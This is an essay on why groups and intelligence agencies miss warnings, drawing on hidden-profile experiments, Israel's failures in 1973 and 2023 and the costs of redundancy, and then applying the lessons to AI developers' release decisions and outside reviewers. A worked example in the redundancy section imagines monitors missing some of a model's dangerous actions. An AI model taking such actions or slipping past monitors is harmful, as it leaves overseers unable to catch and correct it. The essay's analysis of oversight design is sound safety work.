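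Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report from the meta-analysis that the quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how fully it pooled its unshared facts, but at only 0.25 with how much it focused the discussion on them. Squaring these gives 31 and 6 per cent of the variation in quality, so getting every fact mentioned seems to matter more than dwelling on it. However, capable groups may simply be better at both sharing facts and making decisions, and correlations can't rule that out. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that sharing information predicted better performance, in 72 studies covering 4,795 groups.

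Better incentives do not seem to solve the problem. In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, group members had the same aims and earned money for choosing well, but the groups still chose the worse option most of the time.

People may still reach the wrong answer after all the information has been shared. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each participant misleading information, then had them read the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. Most still missed the right answer, because they judged the new facts by the preference they had already formed. Knowing other people's preferences also makes people less likely to find the right answer. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61 per cent of participants solved the task when they didn't know what the others preferred, and 28 per cent when they did. Among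 face-to-face groups, 40 per cent succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7 per cent when they exchanged preferences first.

These tasks are artificial, and the researchers arranged the facts to mislead. An organisation can't know beforehand whether its own facts are arranged like that, but the precaution takes little effort because people only have to share what they know before giving their opinions.

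### What Israel changed after 1973

After the Yom Kippur War, the Agranat Commission objected to Military Intelligence's monopoly on assessment. It recommended that the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry acquire their own research staffs.

Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, traces this idea to one member of the commission, the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin. In 1963 Yadin had helped write a report on the intelligence services, which nobody acted on. The report followed a quarrel over rockets that German engineers were developing in Egypt. Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, assessed the threat differently from Military Intelligence. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion forced Harel out and gave his job to the head of Military Intelligence.

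Oren doubts that the monopoly caused the surprise of 1973. He argues that the commission protected Prime Minister Meir and Defence Minister Dayan by presenting them as wholly dependent on Military Intelligence, which had told them that war was of "low probability". Yet on 25 September King Hussein of Jordan had personally warned Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Oren thinks the leaders saw greater drawbacks in responding to the signs than in waiting, especially three weeks before an election, and were confident that the army could easily repel an invasion.

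If so, they had underestimated how harmful a miss would be, and a second agency reporting "medium probability" might not have changed their decision. This is a good reason not to expect much from extra assessments. The monopoly may still have contributed, though, because the chief of staff was also relying on listening devices that only Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, could order switched on.

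The reform brought academics and other new people into the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry, which Oren counts as a benefit. But Military Intelligence kept its central place. Jones and Geist Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, say that it takes up most of the intelligence budget and that proposals to reduce its dominance have failed because of turf wars.

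Israeli Military Intelligence also set up a devil's advocate office, Ipcha Mistabra, to challenge prevailing assessments. A "Different Opinion" procedure was supposed to carry dissenting views from staff of any rank to senior officers. Israel had therefore adopted, at least formally, much of what reformers usually recommend.

### The warnings before October 2023

In January 2024 the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 reported that the head of the devil's advocate office had issued four warnings in the three weeks before the Hamas attack. He warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel because the strategic situation was changing. The officer says two of his written assessments went to decision makers throughout the army and the government.

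How much these warnings should have counted depends on how often the office issued them. An office whose job is to contradict the official view may warn of war whether or not war is coming, just as the researcher in Betts's story always denied that it was. Four warnings in three weeks would be a strong signal from an office that usually issued one a year. If four was its usual number, readers could have learned something new only from the arguments in them. The warnings were also broad. The office predicted a confrontation but gave no date, and Israel had already had several confrontations with armed groups in Gaza in the previous decade.

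More than a year before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army had a Hamas plan for invading southern Israel, which the army called "Jericho Wall". In July 2023, according to The New York Times, an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan and that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out. Her superiors dismissed the plan as aspirational. She sent further warnings, the last a few days before the attack.

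Harding (2024), in *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again*, describes a report on Hamas's raid training that Unit 8200 wrote weeks before the attack. Fighters had practised taking over a mock army outpost, and the unit warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. Hamas took 251 in the attack. Conscripts watching the border through surveillance cameras also reported Hamas training to destroy border posts and attack mock tanks. Jones and Geist Pinfold say Southern Command's senior intelligence officer dismissed such reports as alarmist.

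Accounts still differ on who received the raid report. Junior members of Unit 8200 say they flagged it to senior officers and were ignored. Army sources told the Israeli broadcaster Kan that the unit had drawn no clear conclusions and had not sent the report to the highest ranks. A junior officer in the Gaza Division found it on 1 October and saw its significance, but discussed it only with even more junior people. Harding, a former CIA analyst, writes that people in this position are tempted to believe someone else will speak up.

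According to Channel 12, the head of Military Intelligence and the commanders of Unit 8200, the Gaza Division and Southern Command had all seen the Jericho Wall plan. Amos Malka, a former head of Military Intelligence, says the analyst's warnings never reached its top ranks. Both accounts could be true, in which case the senior officers knew that Hamas had a plan and the junior ones knew that Hamas was rehearsing it. Each fact is fairly easy to dismiss without the other, so this may have been a much larger hidden profile than Stasser and Titus's.

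Many of the people who gave warnings were young women of low rank, and some Israelis blame sexism for the failure to heed them. Jones and Geist Pinfold think bias may have played a part but are wary of giving it too much weight. Their caution seems right, because officers also dismissed the plan that came from Hamas itself.

### What the inquiries found

The Israeli army published its inquiries in February 2025. Lappin, in *‘There was no focal point on Oct. 7'*, quotes an army official who said that over the years there had been "no systematic or significant effort" to challenge the strategy on Gaza. Nobody discussed in depth what would happen if it was wrong. Israel had an office to challenge prevailing views, but it may have left this one alone for years or challenged it without effect. A warning in September could hardly have undone a policy that the army and the government had followed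 for years.

The inquiries also found no structured assessment of the situation at any level of intelligence on the night before the attack. Hanan Gefen, a former commander of Unit 8200, told Lappin that reports were arriving from the Shin Bet, surveillance and other units, but that he could find nobody who had put them together and concluded that the situation had changed. He said people looked only at that night's reports, not at those of the preceding days.

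Gefen has some stake in this explanation, because it moves the blame away from the unit he once led. Commanders can reply that the intelligence was not clear enough to act on. But the committee that reviewed the inquiries in November 2025 also concluded that a lack of intelligence had not caused the surprise.

Agranat recommended more assessors, while Gefen wants one place where someone combines the reports. A country can do both, but a single combined assessment can become the privileged source, as finished intelligence did in 1973. Whoever writes it should therefore state which sources disagree with it, and the dissenters need a way to reach the decision maker directly.

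### Backup and its costs

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication, which reformers usually regard as waste, in government. Engineers make reliable systems out of unreliable parts by adding spares, and he argued that public agencies could do the same. If three offices each miss 10 per cent of dangers and their misses are independent, only one danger in 1,000 will be missed by all three.

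In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, described three ways this can go wrong. One is a fault that all the parts share, such as the blind spot that left three detectors little better than one. An extra part can even introduce the fault. For example, every additional guard at a nuclear site is another person who might help a thief.

The second problem is that each watcher may leave the work to another. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* notes that a related effect, which psychologists call social loafing, occurs when nobody can single out one member as responsible for a failure. If one watcher working alone catches 90 per cent of dangers, two who each relax and catch 65 per cent will together catch only 88 per cent (1 − 0.35²). The pair does better than the single watcher only if each still catches more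 than about 68 per cent. The junior officer in the Gaza Division may have relied on someone else in this way, and the agencies that handled Curveball's reports each left the checking to others.

Sagan's third problem is that people take greater risks because they have backup. Imagine a developer whose monitor misses one in ten of a model's dangerous actions. With a second, independent monitor that is just as good, the pair misses one in 100. If the developer then gives the model ten times as many risky tasks, the number of dangerous actions that nobody notices is the same as before:

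one monitor: 100 dangerous actions × 0.10 = 10 missed

two monitors: 1,000 dangerous actions × 0.01 = 10 missed

The developer may think the extra work is worth it, but the second monitor has not made anyone safer.

Landau's argument for redundancy holds when the watchers work in different ways and each remains responsible for a particular task. Sagan's objections mostly concern organisations that add watchers without attending to either condition. Neither argument establishes how often redundancy helps in practice.

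More watchers also raise more false alarms, and people remember them. Early in 2023, Israeli intelligence warned of an attack that never came. Some press reports say Hamas had planned its assault for the eve of Passover and called it off after noticing changes in the army's positions. The army treated the warning as a false alarm, which may have made officers reluctant to pass on later warnings.

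How much trust should such a source lose? In an invented example, a commander thinks a source is equally likely to be good, with half of its alarms true, or poor, with only 5 per cent true. He also thinks that when an alarm is true, there is a 50 per cent chance that the enemy will notice the response and call off the attack. An alarm with no attack then has these probabilities:

good source: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.75

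poor source: 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.975

Each alarm without an attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so four of them lower the chance that the source is good from 50 to 26 per cent. A commander who forgot that attacks can be cancelled would use a ratio of 0.53 and put the chance at 7 per cent. He would probably stop listening to the source, although it might have prevented an attack or two.

### Which arrangements have evidence behind them

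Most of the experimental evidence comes from hidden-profile tasks. Nicholson and colleagues review what happened when researchers changed the way groups worked:

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Made the group more accountable to an outside audience | No improvement |
| Assigned each member a candidate to argue for | More unshared facts discussed, but no better decisions |
| Made the group rank every option | More sharing and better decisions |
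| Made it clearer who knew what | More sharing and better decisions |
| Encouraged critical thinking instead of consensus | Better decisions |
| Had groups exchange facts before preferences | 40% of groups solved the task, against 7% |

Nicholson and colleagues also devised and tested an exercise in which group members imagined that their decision had gone badly wrong and explained why. The exercise improved information sharing and decisions in a hiring task.

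Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, in *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), found that groups using a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers warn that the benefit may shrink when the facts are more misleading, which is when organisations need it most.

Real disagreement probably helps more than appointing a dissenter. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2002) found that groups used more of their unshared information when a minority preferred another option, although decisions improved only partly. Groups did best when every member preferred a different option. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, by contrast, dividing a group between two inferior candidates did not help. Disagreement seems most useful when somebody already favours the right answer. An organisation can't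 arrange that by appointing a dissenter, but it can keep the dissenters it already has.

The main evidence on competing teams comes from history. Israel's rival assessors did not prevent the surprise attack of 2023, but nobody can count the smaller mistakes they may have corrected in the fifty years before it. Patton's and Bradley's staffs reached different conclusions about the Ardennes from the same decrypts, which shows that a second team can see what the first one misses, but that its view helps little if it isn't shared outside its own headquarters.

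Sourcing standards address a different problem, where readers do not know what a judgement rests on. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the United States first issued in 2007, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. An estimate of Iraq's biological weapons written to that standard should have made its dependence on Curveball much harder to overlook.

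The evidence for such standards is indirect. Groups did better when members had a clearer idea of who knew what, and readers judged agreement among sources more sensibly when they could see that the sources were independent. An inspector can check whether a paper follows the directive, but a paper that describes its sources accurately can still be wrong. The description itself can also be wrong, since an analyst who mistakenly believes that four informants are independent will honestly describe them that way.

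*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes pairs of people making judgements together. Pairs of similar ability gained from working together, but pairs of very different ability did worse. Any arrangement for hearing all the sources should therefore ensure that every report is considered, but give more weight to the better ones.

### Outside reviewers of AI developers

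An AI developer deciding whether to release a model can easily create a hidden profile. For example, the team running behavioural tests, the team reading the model's activations and the team monitoring its use inside the company might each have one worrying result that the others haven't seen. If everyone at the meeting has read the same reassuring draft of the system card, they will probably discuss that instead.

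The decision maker may also not understand the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but that pressure to release quickly and documents drafted by AI have weakened that connection. They propose that the decision maker sign a personal statement that she understands the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision itself, and why it has been framed that way. Tests would check whether she can explain and challenge these things, predict what follows from them, and revise her view. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

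Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. Doing so led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, which is promising. But they devised the method themselves, and nobody has yet taken the tests they wrote. The tests could usefully include a question about which source would change the decision if withdrawn.

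METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Outside reviewers can find weak steps in an argument, as the review of DeepMind's safety case did. But if they work only from evidence the developer supplied, they provide a second opinion on the same sources. They add a source only when they run their own tests or see records the developer did not select.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, may be better placed to do both. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match it. The value of these commitments will depend on whether the evaluators can choose what to look at, whether they report before or after a release, and whom they may tell if the company disagrees with them. Evaluators who stay at a company for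 long may also come to share its assumptions, so some rotation would help.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. Checking whether a developer followed its own procedures is much easier than checking whether it judged the risk soundly, and a developer can pass the first kind of audit and still have misjudged the risk. The experience of the English health service suggests that auditors should collect some of the evidence themselves, since patients' answers exposed the gap in the hospitals' figures.

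Sagan's objections apply to all of these reviewers. A developer's own staff may check less carefully because METR will read the report, while METR may assume that the staff have checked the raw data. The company may also release a riskier model because outsiders have looked at it. Naming one person responsible for each check would reduce the danger that staff and reviewers rely on each other. To see whether outside review leads it to take more risk, the developer can record beforehand what it would release without a review, then compare that with what it releases afterwards.

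A developer can deal with the hidden profile problem without outsiders. Before the release meeting, each team writes down its most worrying result and how it got that result. Everyone reads all of these before anyone says whether to release the model.
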